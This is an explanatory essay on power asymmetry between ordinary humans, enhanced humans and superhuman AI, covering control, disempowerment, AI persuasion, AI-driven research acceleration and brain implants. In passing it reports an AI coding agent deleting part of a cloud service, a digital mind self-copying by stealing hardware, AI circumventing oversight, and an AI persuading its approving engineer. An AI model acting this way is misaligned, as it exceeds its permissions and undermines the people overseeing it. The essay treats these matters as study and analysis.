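# Power asymmetry between ordinary humans, posthumans and superhuman AI

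## What it means for machines to have more power than people

A power asymmetry exists when one party can impose outcomes that the other cannot prevent or reverse. A parent has this kind of power over a small child, and a prison governor has it over the inmates. Writers on artificial intelligence and human enhancement ask whether ordinary people might one day be the weaker party, facing either machines or people whom technology has changed so much that the word "human" no longer fits them well. The question belongs partly to political philosophy and bioethics and partly to economics and game theory, and much of the disagreement about it comes from people using the same words for different things.

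### Kinds of more capable being

*Superhuman AI* is an AI system that outperforms the best humans at a stated range of tasks. The range matters because a system can be superhuman at one task and useless at nearly everything else, as a chess program on a phone is.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines *superintelligence* as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains. A superintelligent household adviser, for example, could file a family's tax return better than any accountant and settle a quarrel between the children better than their grandmother. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) uses the term more loosely, for a system that surpasses either the brightest individual minds or the combined intelligence of humanity. The gap between the two is large, since a machine cleverer than any single person might still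 lose to all of humanity working together.

A *posthuman* is a being descended from or made out of a human, with basic capacities far beyond those of present humans. According to EBSCO's *Posthuman*, Bostrom requires only one such capacity (healthspan, cognition or emotion) to be well above the maximum that people can reach without technology. A woman who still had the body and memory of a thirty-year-old at 180 would qualify. Bostrom's *Transhumanist Values* cautions that humans may be as unable to imagine a posthuman's concerns as chimpanzees are to understand what it is like to be human.

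A *quasi-machine being* is a person whose mind runs partly or wholly on machine hardware. Someone with an implant that supplied a forgotten name as a memory would be one, but someone who looks up the name on a phone is not. The extreme case is *whole brain emulation*, a computer simulation of a particular brain, detailed enough to think and act as that brain would. These categories overlap. An emulated person who thought a thousand times faster than the original would be both posthuman and quasi-machine, and for many practical purposes hard to tell from an AI.

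The fear that machines might outmatch people is older than the technology. I. J. Good (1966), a British mathematician, defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person. He reasoned that, because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion". The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The roboticist Hans Moravec took a more positive view in his 1988 book *Mind Children*, describing intelligent machines as humanity's offspring and heirs.

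Human enhancement has a separate history. In *Transhumanism*, Farman (2022) traces the word "transhumanism" to the biologist Julian Huxley in 1957 and dates the first World Transhumanist Association to 1998. He distinguishes "carbon-based" transhumanists, who want to improve the body, from "silicon-based" ones, who look to minds on computers. Bioethicists have argued about enhancement since about 2000. In *In defense of posthuman dignity*, Bostrom (2005) contrasted transhumanists, who want enhancement to be widely available and largely a matter of personal choice, with "bioconservatives" such as Leon Kass and Francis Fukuyama, who generally oppose using technology to modify human nature.

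### Is "superhuman" the right word?

In *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, an essay in *Noema*, the philosopher Shannon Vallor objects to calling AI "superhuman". The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio defines superhuman AI as a system that "outperforms humans on a vast array of tasks", and OpenAI defines artificial general intelligence by "economically valuable work". Vallor replies that both definitions count tasks, but much of what people do with their intelligence is not a task. Anyone who treats playing with a child as a search for the most efficient solution, for example, is doing it wrong. She argues that in ordinary speech "superhuman" means having human qualities to a greater degree. Superman qualifies because he loves and grieves more deeply than other people as well as flying, whereas nobody calls cheetahs superhuman for being fast. If beating people at a task were enough,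 Vallor adds, computers would have been superhuman since the Second World War, when the British computer Colossus broke codes faster than any person could. She also thinks the label is harmful, because people who learn to see themselves as slow machines may stop insisting on the standards of dignity and autonomy that labour and human rights movements won for them.

Someone who accepts nearly all of this can still worry about power. A cheetah can outrun any person without being superhuman. Likewise, a machine that cannot grieve could still win contracts and find the flaws in a rival's defences. In its definitions, *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) counts anything that shows enough goal-directed behaviour as able to set goals, just as a corporation can be said to want profit without feeling anything.

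Some philosophers hold that a system has no goals unless it "gives a damn", which on their view requires a body and a place in a social world. Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, thinks this argument should shift people's estimates somewhat but doubts that it is decisive, because later systems might meet the condition and a less demanding kind of goal-directedness may be enough to cause trouble.

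Vallor's objection still has force against a different inference, that machines which perform better than people are worth more or ought to decide. It also leaves open how much human power depends on things like trust and loyalty, which may not reduce to task performance. Her Colossus example counts against equating better performance with power, because the machine outperformed every human codebreaker at its job and held no power.

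### Capability, power and control

Colossus had *capability*, meaning what an agent can do given access and resources. *Power* is the resources, access and influence that help an agent reach many different goals. Money is the standard example. A dull heir to a fortune has power without much capability, and a brilliant prisoner in solitary confinement has the reverse.

Bales separates two senses of power that arguments about AI tend to blur. Power-to is the capacity to do a broad range of things, and power-over is the ability to get others to do what they otherwise would not. A researcher who cures cancer gains power-to from the resulting wealth, and the patients gain it too because they have more years in which to act. Nobody has to lose anything. Power-over is always held over someone, but it can be harmless, as when a basketball coach directs a team that has agreed to it and benefits from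 it. The usual argument that AI systems will seek power concerns power-to, since it rests on the claim that money and technology are useful for almost any goal. Bales shows that the inference from "machines gain power" to "people lose it" is therefore invalid without further premises, for instance that machines would take resources people need or would find it useful to control people.

Control is separate from power. Chin and colleagues define it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals that are not a foregone conclusion, and to achieve them reliably. Nobody controls the sunrise, since it happens whatever anyone does, and an honest lottery player does not control whether the ticket wins. Control requires the ability to set and revise goals, a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, and enough capacity to cope with changes in the environment. For example, a heating system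 with an accurate thermostat but a weak boiler can't keep a room warm in a blizzard, even if its loop works perfectly. Any helpers must also have goals that fit well enough with those of the person or group they serve.

Control therefore always belongs to somebody and holds at some level. Chin and colleagues write it as a function *f(g, s)*, which takes a goal *g* and a system *s* for reaching it and returns "yes" if the goal is plausible and the system reliable enough. The same person can have control for one goal but not for another, even when one is a step towards the other. A shepherd with a dog cannot direct each sheep but can still move the flock. A delivery company does not decide how its drivers brake, but if one truck ends up in a ditch, it can send another to carry the parcels. In December 2025, Amazon temporarily lost control of its cloud service, though not of the company, when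 an AI coding agent called Kiro deleted and rewrote part of the service, causing a regional outage of more than 13 hours.

One loss can also lead to a worse one. The Titanic could have stayed afloat with four ruptured compartments, but the iceberg opened five, and the crew lost the ship. Chin and colleagues point out that enough lifeboats and a prompt evacuation would probably still have got the passengers to New York. For AI, this suggests asking what would limit the harm from a failure as well as how likely the failure is. People can also lose control without any machine gaining it, as when AI-generated fake evidence overwhelms a court.

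Under this broad definition, anyone who misses a train has lost some control, but the fear about AI is of a loss that is larger and harder to undo. Narrower definitions differ. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) applies the term when developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system. It also reports the International AI Safety Report's distinction between passive loss, where people delegate important decisions out of trust or competitive pressure, and active loss, where AI systems circumvent or oppose human oversight. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) reviewed the definitions in the AI literature and found no consensus that policymakers could use. A workable compromise is to reserve *loss of control* for a state in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop the systems that shape their lives.

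### Four outcomes that come apart

Discussions of AI risk often group extinction, loss of control, oppression and domination together. Amadori and colleagues, for example, describe an "extinction doctrine" among experts that covers both human extinction and permanent human disempowerment. Any of the four can happen without the others, and a safeguard against one may not prevent the rest.

Humans could go extinct while every machine still obeyed its owner. An asteroid could kill everyone, and so could a laboratory accident with a pathogen that an obedient AI system had helped to design. Bales accepts that extinction would plausibly end human influence over civilisation, but he allows one exception, in which machines keep carrying out a human plan after the last human has died.

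People can lose control of machines without anyone being killed, mistreated or dominated. This happened in the Flash Crash of 2010, when ordinary trading programs fell into a feedback loop and briefly crashed the stock market. Some people might even welcome a lasting loss of control. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) warns that people may cede economic and political functions to AI step by step. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a commentary on it, replies that if the AI is aligned, meaning that its goals fit what people want, the handover could be very good, given how selfish and incompetent humans can be.

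*Oppression* is the systematic unjust treatment of one group by a more powerful one. Between 2013 and 2019, the Dutch authorities used AI to flag "high-risk" applicants for welfare payments. The system discriminated against some groups, and thousands of families were falsely accused of fraud. Officials had not lost control of the system, since they could have switched it off at any time. Whether the families also suffered domination is arguable. The authorities answered to courts and a parliament, and the government resigned over the scandal in 2021, but this check came very late for the families. Amadori and colleagues' "dominance doctrine" describes oppression on a far larger scale, in which the first state or company to build superintelligence keeps it under control and uses it to overpower everyone else. By contrast, *Gradual Disempowerment* describes a state run by AI that nobody can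 correct and that treats its surviving citizens as a nuisance to be managed.

The philosopher Philip Pettit uses *domination* to mean living under another's unchecked power to interfere, whether or not the other uses it. Suppose one company owns the AI system that runs a town's water, payments and police, and no court or rival could stop the company from cutting off a resident. The company never does this, its engineers reliably control the system, and everyone is treated well. The residents are still dominated in Pettit's sense, because their comfort depends on the company's goodwill.

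*Disempowerment* is a wider term that means humanity losing most of its influence over the future, whether suddenly or gradually. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes people who remain numerous and prosperous but have no say in civilisation's direction, and counts this as permanent only if they also have no realistic way to regain their influence. Bales distinguishes incapacitation, where people can no longer build decent daily lives, from disenfranchisement, where humanity no longer shapes how civilisation develops. Comfortable people could be disenfranchised for a long time before they noticed.

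### Who holds the power now

At present the asymmetry mostly favours humans. People train AI systems, copy them, restrict what they can do and delete them. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes the character and values the company wants its Claude models to have, acknowledges "important asymmetries of information (and of power more generally)" between company and model. Anthropic deploys Claude to earn revenue, experiments on it and limits its options, and accepts that this raises questions about what consent a model can give. The company has made some concessions, though Claude has no means of enforcing them. It has promised to keep the weights (the stored numbers that make up a trained model) of every model it has deployed, except in extreme cases such as a legal duty to delete them, and some models can end conversations with abusive users.

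Some of what looks like the power of machines over people is held by the few people and organisations that run the machines. Three companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, accounted for 88 per cent of businesses' use of large language models through paid programming interfaces in 2025, according to a figure cited by Chin and colleagues. The Dutch families had no say over the system that flagged them.

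The companies do not fully control their models either. Anthropic asks Claude to accept correction from legitimate human oversight and explains its reasons at length, hoping that the model will come to agree. It also concedes that its training methods are "imperfect and imprecise", so it cannot be sure that they will produce the model it describes.

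## How machine abilities pull ahead of human ones

People can add chips to an AI system but have no comparable way to add neurons to their own brains. Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, gave an early list of the advantages that AI and emulated brains have over biological minds. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) contains a similar list. Both works predate modern language models, and some of the advantages they describe are now routine while others are still speculative.

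### Where the advantages come from

The simplest machine advantage is speed. Bostrom notes that neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while an ordinary processor runs at about two billion cycles a second. That comparison overstates the processor's advantage, since the brain does an enormous amount of work in parallel. But Sotala calculates that even a mind running only 10 per cent faster than an equally skilled rival gains more than a month of thinking time every year. In a cyberattack, the faster party can act before the slower one understands what is happening.

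Copying matters at least as much. It takes about thirty years from birth to produce a surgeon, and another thirty to produce the next. Anyone who has the weights of a trained AI system and enough hardware can start a second copy almost at once, and running costs have been falling fast. Sotala also estimated that a digital mind stealing its hardware by infecting other people's computers could make about 12,000 copies of itself if it controlled as many machines as the largest criminal networks of the time. The estimate assumed home computers a hundred times as powerful as those of 2012, with about thirty running each copy. The largest current models need specialised chips in data centres, which makes theft on that scale harder, but a company can run that many copies legally by renting the chips.

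Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, has put most weight on the ability of identical copies of a network to share what they learn. Suppose a thousand copies each read a different thousandth of a library. Each copy works out how its connection strengths should change based on what it has read. The training program averages these changes and applies the result to all the copies, so every copy has learned from the whole library. Two people can't do this because their brains are wired differently, and the strength of a connection in one brain is of no use in the other. They have to use language, which Hinton estimates carries only about a hundred bits per sentence.

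This kind of sharing happens during training. After a model is released, its copies typically run with fixed weights, so a copy that discovers something can pass it to the others only as text or code, unless the company later trains on a record of the discovery. Even so, a written procedure that works for one copy will probably work for all of them. Sotala imagined a stronger form of sharing, in which minds would trade whole skills as self-contained modules.

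Working memory is another difference. Bostrom puts human working memory at four or five items, which is why a lawyer reading a 600-page contract has to keep turning back. Sotala suggests that extra parallel computing power might act like a larger working memory, letting a mind follow more trains of thought and weigh more considerations before deciding, even when it could not speed up any single train of thought.

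Groups of copies might also work together better than groups of people. The economist Mancur Olson showed in 1965 that large groups of self-interested people struggle to achieve even goals they all share. Each member's contribution is too small to matter, and everyone benefits from success whether or not they helped, so each is tempted to leave the work to others. Copies that all care about the same outcome, and do not mind which of them survives, would not have this problem. But being copies is not enough, since two copies of a selfish person would each want the same house for themselves. Sotala accepts that emulated people might cooperate no better than people do now. Identical copies also share their flaws, so a trick that fools one may fool them all.

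Sotala argues that companies, churches and governments can add members but can't make them think faster. They also tend to become less efficient as they grow, and small factions can take them over for their own purposes. Sotala's argument answers a sceptic who might say that such organisations already outperform any single person, so AI would only make strong organisations somewhat stronger.

A digital mind's most speculative advantage is the ability to edit its own design. It could try a change on thousands of copies, keep the ones that improved and delete the rest. Better algorithms can improve performance more than better hardware does. On one production-planning benchmark, performance improved by a factor of about 43 million between 1988 and 2003, with hardware accounting for a factor of about 1,000 and algorithms for the remaining 43,000. Self-editing can also go wrong. An emulated person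 grieving for friends might remove the distress by editing in a belief that the friends were still alive, and would then see no reason to undo the change.

How well an AI system can improve itself depends on how well it can understand its own workings. Today's models consist of billions of numbers, and nobody, including the model, can see how it works just by reading them. An AI system that helps improve its successor therefore works much as human researchers do, by running experiments.

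### What 880,000 agent-hours are worth

In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. According to Live Science, about 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours. That is about 880,000 agent-hours, or 440 working years of 2,000 hours each. Credit is disputed, since the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen.

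The agents did not necessarily do what one mathematician would do in 440 years, because some steps have to wait for others and extra workers don't shorten them. Amdahl's law, a standard result in computing that Sotala uses, gives the speed-up from *n* processors as 1/((1 − *f*) + *f*/*n*), where *f* is the fraction of the work that can run in parallel. If 95 per cent of a proof could run in parallel, 10,000 agents would finish only about 20 times as fast as one. A single agent would then have needed about 1,760 hours, less than one working year. The 95 per cent is an illustration, but the speed-up falls far short of 10,000 for any problem with a substantial sequential part.

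Extra agents help more when the hard part is finding the right approach. If 10,000 agents each have a one in 10,000 chance of finding it, and their attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63 per cent. But copies of the same model are not independent and may all try the same things.

An hour of an agent's work also differs from an hour of a person's. An agent can write in a second what takes a person several minutes, but it may also spend an hour on an approach that a specialist would drop at once, so the conversion could be wrong in either direction. For questions about power, the 88 hours is probably the more useful number, because a rival who needs a year to respond to a move made in four days may respond too late.

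### Persuasion and diagnosis

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with expert human persuaders. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal on a 100-point scale before and after discussing it by text for about 14 minutes with an AI or a human. They were not told which. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Compared with a non-political chat, the debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points, and the AI systems moved it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. When 43 of the debaters returned after eight hours of coaching with the AI that had outperformed them, they still trailed by 4.1 points.

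The AI's lead over the coached debaters came from speed. It wrote 294 words per message in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers held the AI to human length and pace, its lead disappeared. Unrestricted, the AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 12 when slowed down, and the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants could barely tell true claims from false ones.

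AI did even better at raising money. In a separate experiment, people talked to either an AI or a professional canvasser and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with a control group, the AI raised donations by 21 pence per person and the canvassers by under 7 pence.

These effects faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted participants five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on giving disappeared within about four and a half months.

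To persuade people, an AI must also get them to listen. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave some of their 3,160 participants a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. After eight weeks it had moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while one openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21. A chatbot can't make its users sit through a political argument, so experiments whose participants agreed to do so probably overstate the danger to elections. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, goes further and argues that superhuman persuasion has not shown up outside studies. This apparent absence is weaker evidence than the field experiment, since a successful covert campaign would be hard to spot.

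AI persuasion can target individuals as well as electorates. A system that needs one engineer to approve a request only has to persuade that engineer, who may spend all day reading what it writes.

Medicine offers a comparison with clearer right answers. In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system in which several AI agents act as consulting doctors. It starts with a patient's complaint, asks questions, orders tests and revises its diagnosis as results arrive. According to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing*, it correctly diagnosed 83.2 per cent of 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, against 36.1 per cent for generalist physicians with reference materials. On 325 emergency cases the figures were 80.3 and 46.8 per cent. The tests it ordered would have cost between a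 third and a half as much as those the physicians chose.

The gap on the difficult cases overstates the system's lead over medicine as a whole. Hospitals normally send such cases to specialists or teams, but the study included neither, according to UA.News' *Microsoft system diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation*. The same article reports that GPT-5, a general-purpose model, scored 78.9 per cent on the difficult cases with only a short prompt. So most of the medical skill came from a product that anyone could buy, and the system's multiple agents mainly saved money on tests.

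The patients were also simulated, and another program could make up an answer when a patient's file had none. The study did not measure whether any patient got better. Libnanews' *Medical Diagnosis* reports that clinicians who checked 71 of the emergency records corrected the official diagnosis in 13, which suggests caution about small differences in score but hardly about a gap of more than 30 points.

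### How far AI speeds up AI research

An advantage in AI research could enlarge all the others, since better research also produces AI systems that are better at persuasion and diagnosis. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested one part of research skill, the ability to choose informative experiments and draw the right conclusions from them. They set eight open-ended tasks, such as selecting data for training a language model. The people and models tested only described their experiments, and the same coding agent ran them all, so programming skill did not affect the comparison. Each attempt had one chip and 40 hours of computing. The researchers recruited 24 experts, at least two per task, and used the best human attempt at each task as the standard.

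Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as that standard, so it needed less than half the computing time to reach a comparable result. The 95 per cent confidence interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, because results varied greatly between tasks. An attempt cost $282 on average for the model and $9,123 for a human expert.

The models' efficiency at reaching good answers has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of their final answers, regardless of the computing used, has doubled only about every 14.6 months and shows no acceleration.

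The models were clearly weak at judging whether a result was real. The strongest human experts began by measuring how much scores varied by chance, and later ignored any gain smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1, another Anthropic model, rarely repeated an experiment to check. None of the 540 model submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a component that was new to the literature, and neither did any of the human submissions. The tasks came with a quick and reliable score, which real research often lacks. Hiding the scoring rule roughly halved the efficiency of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, but with only four tasks, that drop could be due to chance.

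Evidence from inside the companies points to a real but partial speed-up. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's research. It found that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain this. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI, but called that number very uncertain. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR thought most useful, so outsiders cannot check much of this.

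Anthropic's staff guessed in informal polls that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR gave these guesses little weight, and even if they were right about some tasks, the company as a whole could have gained much less. By Amdahl's law, if half of the work becomes 12 times as fast and the other half doesn't change, the whole becomes only about 1.8 times as fast. The unchanged half may also be the more important one. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which the Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish summarised METR as concluding that AI can't yet, on its own, make the most important contributions to training a model.

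Google DeepMind made more cautious claims in its October 2026 report on its Gemini 4 Argon model. iXBT's *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ* (2026) gives the main figures. AI wrote more than 75 per cent of the company's production code, but staff fully handed over only 11.9 per cent of code changes to agents, up from 7.5 per cent in April. The rest still needed human help. People remained central to choosing research directions, designing experiments and working out why a training run had failed. DeepMind found no significant speed-up in its research as a whole. Its internal index of model ability had risen faster since April, at 0.118 points a month compared with 0.091 before, but the difference was not statistically significant.

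Six weeks later, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, credited self-improvement for the recent leap in Gemini's abilities and promised to keep human oversight of the process (Mathur, 2026, *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*). This conflicts less with the earlier account than it seems to, because a 30 per cent increase that fails a significance test is compatible with either no acceleration or a substantial one. But Kavukcuoglu was speaking in an interview while his company was competing for the top of the benchmarks, so his remark should count for less than the October measurements until DeepMind publishes new ones.

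### Why the weak spots matter

None of these tests required a machine to move anything. Moravec observed in *Mind Children* that it is easier to make a computer play draughts like an adult than to give it the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. Machines are still weak at physical work, partly because the advantages of software shrink when a job involves matter. Copying the program that runs a robot arm does not produce a second arm, and a planner that thinks a thousand times faster than a builder still has to wait for the concrete to set. Sotala applies the same point to self-improvement, since minds that designed faster chips would have to wait for somebody to manufacture them.

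Even within computer work, AI ability is very uneven. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that the company's agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March 2026. Agents succeeded alone at 79 per cent of tasks in monitoring training runs, 35 per cent in launching them, and 25 per cent in writing the code that serves a finished model to users.

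An average of these three rates, also about 46 per cent, would be a poor guide to what the agents can do without people. Suppose a project needs one task of each type, with a single try at each and independent chances of success. The agents would complete the project about 7 per cent of the time. If the two weaker rates rose to 79 per cent, the average would less than double, but the chance of completing the project would rise sevenfold, to about 49 per cent. Real agents can retry, which reduces the effect. But the person who does the step that machines can't do has a good deal of influence over the result, and may lose it quite suddenly, after years in which the loss was hard to predict from the average score.

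An average can also understate how dangerous a system is. A system that is very bad at most things may still be dangerous if it is very good at one, such as finding flaws in the software that runs a power grid. Its weaknesses protect people only if the system, or whoever is using it, can't get someone else to do the missing work, for example by paying a courier to carry a parcel.

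## Whether enhanced humans could keep up with machines

Some people who expect machines to pull ahead propose joining them. Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and futurist, argued in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) that humans would merge with their technology, and in a 2024 sequel he expected microscopic robots to link human brains to computers during the 2030s. Elon Musk gives a similar reason for Neuralink, the brain implant company he co-founded. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) quotes him saying in 2018 that its long-term purpose is to let people be "symbiotic with AI", since fingers are too slow for communicating with a computer. Farman finds an earlier version of the idea in the books of Robert Ettinger, the physics teacher who started cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them) and wanted humanity to become transhuman so that it would not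 fall behind.

Merging with machines can protect people from inferiority only if enhancement improves them about as fast as machines improve and the human part adds something. If the machine part would do just as well alone, a competitor who leaves the human out gets the same performance for less money.

### Choosing embryos

Embryo selection alters no genes. A couple goes through in vitro fertilisation (IVF), the clinic takes a few cells from each embryo, and a company reads the DNA and calculates a score from the small effects of a great many genetic variants. The parents use the scores to decide which embryo to implant. The expected gain in IQ is roughly

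gain ≈ *i*(*n*) × 15 × √(*r*²/2)

where *n* is the number of embryos, *i*(*n*) is the expected highest value among *n* random draws from a standard normal distribution, 15 is the standard deviation of IQ, and *r*² is the share of IQ variance that the score explains. The division by two is there because the genetic variance between siblings is half that of the whole population, as The Infinitesimal's *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* explains. The highest of ten draws averages about 1.54. A score with an *r*² of 0.10 would therefore give 1.54 × 15 × √0.05, or about 5 points.

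The right *r*² is one that holds up within families. Some early scores partly picked up variants that were more common in well-off families, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection*, and the parents' money cannot explain differences between their own children. Researchers therefore check whether the sibling with the higher score does better. The best recent figure from such comparisons is an association of about 0.45 with general ability, after a correction for the noise in short tests. That is an *r*² of about 0.20, which means that selecting from ten embryos would gain a little over 7 points, enough to move a child from the middle of the population to about the 69th percentile. Ordinary siblings differ by about 12 points on average, so many parents would not notice the gain.

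Most couples would get less than that, because embryos fail at every stage. In 2016, Gwern's *Embryo selection* modelled these losses in two groups of real IVF patients and estimated gains of only 0.39 and 0.68 points. Scores were much weaker then, but couples still lose embryos at every stage. Even with today's score, a couple with three usable embryos could expect about 4 points.

More embryos would help, though with quickly diminishing returns. SynBioBeta's *Herasight Develops Genetic Tests for Embryos That Can Reduce Disease* describes hopes of making eggs and sperm from ordinary body cells, which could give a couple a hundred embryos instead of ten. By the formula, that would raise the gain from 7 points to about 12. A more radical version, which nobody has done with human embryos, would make eggs and sperm from the selected embryos themselves and repeat the process, allowing several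 generations of selection in the laboratory before anyone is born. Carl Shulman and Bostrom, in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014), estimated that five rounds of choosing the best of ten might add up to 65 points.

However large the gain from embryo selection, it takes a generation to arrive. A child from an embryo chosen in 2026 will start a research career around 2050, whereas OpenAI went from releasing ChatGPT to publishing a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in less than four years. The child, however bright, will also have only one brain, which will run at the usual speed and can't be copied.

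### Implants and the ten-bit limit

Embryo selection can't enhance people who are already adults, but they can have a brain–computer interface surgically implanted. The interface records the activity of neurons and uses software, called a decoder, to turn it into commands. Neuralink's implant has 1,024 electrodes on 64 flexible threads, which a surgical robot inserts into the part of the brain that controls movement, according to Business Today's *Control computers with your thoughts*. When a paralysed person tries to move a hand, the implant lets them move a cursor. Neuralink had given implants to more than 30 people by November 2026, when American regulators allowed it to begin a late-stage trial in patients with the nerve disease ALS, as Engadget's *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients* (2026) reports.

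The results matter a great deal to the participants. One used a robotic arm to feed himself, and others typed up to 40 words a minute by imagining finger movements, according to Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026). El Español's *La telepatía de Elon Musk coge forma* (2026) reports a faster rate, 75 words a minute, for a prototype that turns attempted speech into a voice.

To compare these speeds with each other and with those of healthy people, researchers convert them into bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely, so a choice among 1,024 equally likely options carries 10 bits. Zheng and Meister apply this measure to a skilled typist, who produces 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist produces about 10 bits a second. Typists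 slow down sharply when the text is a random string of letters. The same conversion works for decoded speech and imagined typing.

| Activity | Bits per second | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Typing by imagined finger movement, 40 words a minute | 3.3 | Converted from Tesla Mag |
| Decoded speech, 75 words a minute | 6.3 | Converted from El Español |
| Typing by hand, 120 words a minute | 10 | Zheng and Meister |
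| Professional play of the video game StarCraft | 10 | Zheng and Meister |
| Listening to English narration, 160 words a minute | 13 | Zheng and Meister |
| Memorising a shuffled pack of cards, record | 18 | Zheng and Meister |
| Reading English | 28–45 | Zheng and Meister |

Neuralink's best result is for moving a cursor. In October 2026 the company announced a record of 11.32 bits a second, up from 10.39, and said this beat most able-bodied people. Chip.pl's *50 tysięcy godzin pracy ludzkiego mózgu nauczyło Neuralink nowej sztuczki* (2026) warns that laboratories use different tasks and counting methods. The warning is justified, because Neuralink puts an ordinary mouse user at 8 to 10 bits a second, while *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse* measured only 4.8 to 6.4. In the same test, the Brainfingers device, which needs no surgery, reached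 less than half a bit a second.

Zheng and Meister use the term "the Musk illusion" for the natural assumption that people think much faster than their hands can move. They looked for human activities in which movement could not be the limit, and found one in blindfolded Rubik's cube competitions. The player studies the cube, then puts on a blindfold and solves it from memory. A record holder took about 5.5 seconds to study a cube that has some 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, which is just under 12 bits a second with hardly any movement. Solving it took about as long. If the hands had been the limit, the studying should have been far quicker.

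Zheng and Meister found rates between about 5 and 50 bits a second in a century of measurements of how fast people process information, although the senses take in about a billion bits a second. They predict that Elon Musk's brain would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits a second however many electrodes were used, and suggest that he could use a telephone instead.

The number is imprecise, since speech comes to 13 or 39 bits a second, depending on how one allows for predictability. But even a rate three or four times higher would be far below the thousands of bits a second at which Zheng and Meister expect machines to work. Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist, called the finding "airtight" for conscious tasks but noted that unconscious ones such as walking might run much faster, according to Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025).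 That exception matters more for controlling artificial legs than for directing an AI system, since deciding what to ask for is a conscious task.

In *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Matt Angle defends fast interfaces on other grounds, though he has a commercial stake as head of the implant maker Paradromics. He compares the implant to a speed camera, which needs a sharp picture to read the few characters on a number plate. Similarly, a decoder may need a huge amount of neural data to recover a slow decision. His company's implant has passed 200 bits a second in preclinical tests (Perkins, Trumpis and colleagues, 2025, *Information transfer rate exceeds 200 bits/second in a high-density intracortical brain-computer interface*), so the hardware need not be what holds people back. Angle also points out that nobody who can see would swap their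 sight for a spoken description. These are good reasons to build better implants for patients, but they do little to support Musk's argument. Angle himself says that, if tasks were all that mattered, present data rates would already let people abandon their bodies and work through robots.

In *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, Jiang (2026) is more open to the argument for merging with machines. The measurements all come from people with ordinary bodies doing fixed tasks, so they cannot rule out a faster inner stream of plans that people never act on. Jiang still expects diminishing returns from better decoders. Improvements first remove errors and predict the next word, but after that the limit is how quickly a person can form and confirm an intention. If a decoder picked up an insult that someone had considered and decided not to say, sending it at once would save time, but the message would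 no longer be theirs.

The best reply to the ten-bit argument is that a few bits can go a long way.

 

Jiang notes that a short sentence can carry a rich meaning between two people who share a history. An AI system that knew its user well could likewise turn "sell the house" into weeks of work. Neuralink has already tested a feature that lets a participant start an AI agent by thinking "Hey Neuralink". But the user could give the same instruction by telephone, and the agent would do the thinking either way. Someone directing many agents could also give each one little supervision. A person who directed 10,000 agents for 88 hours, the size of the Navier–Stokes effort, and gave instructions at 10 bits a second without sleeping could send each agent about 63 words in total.

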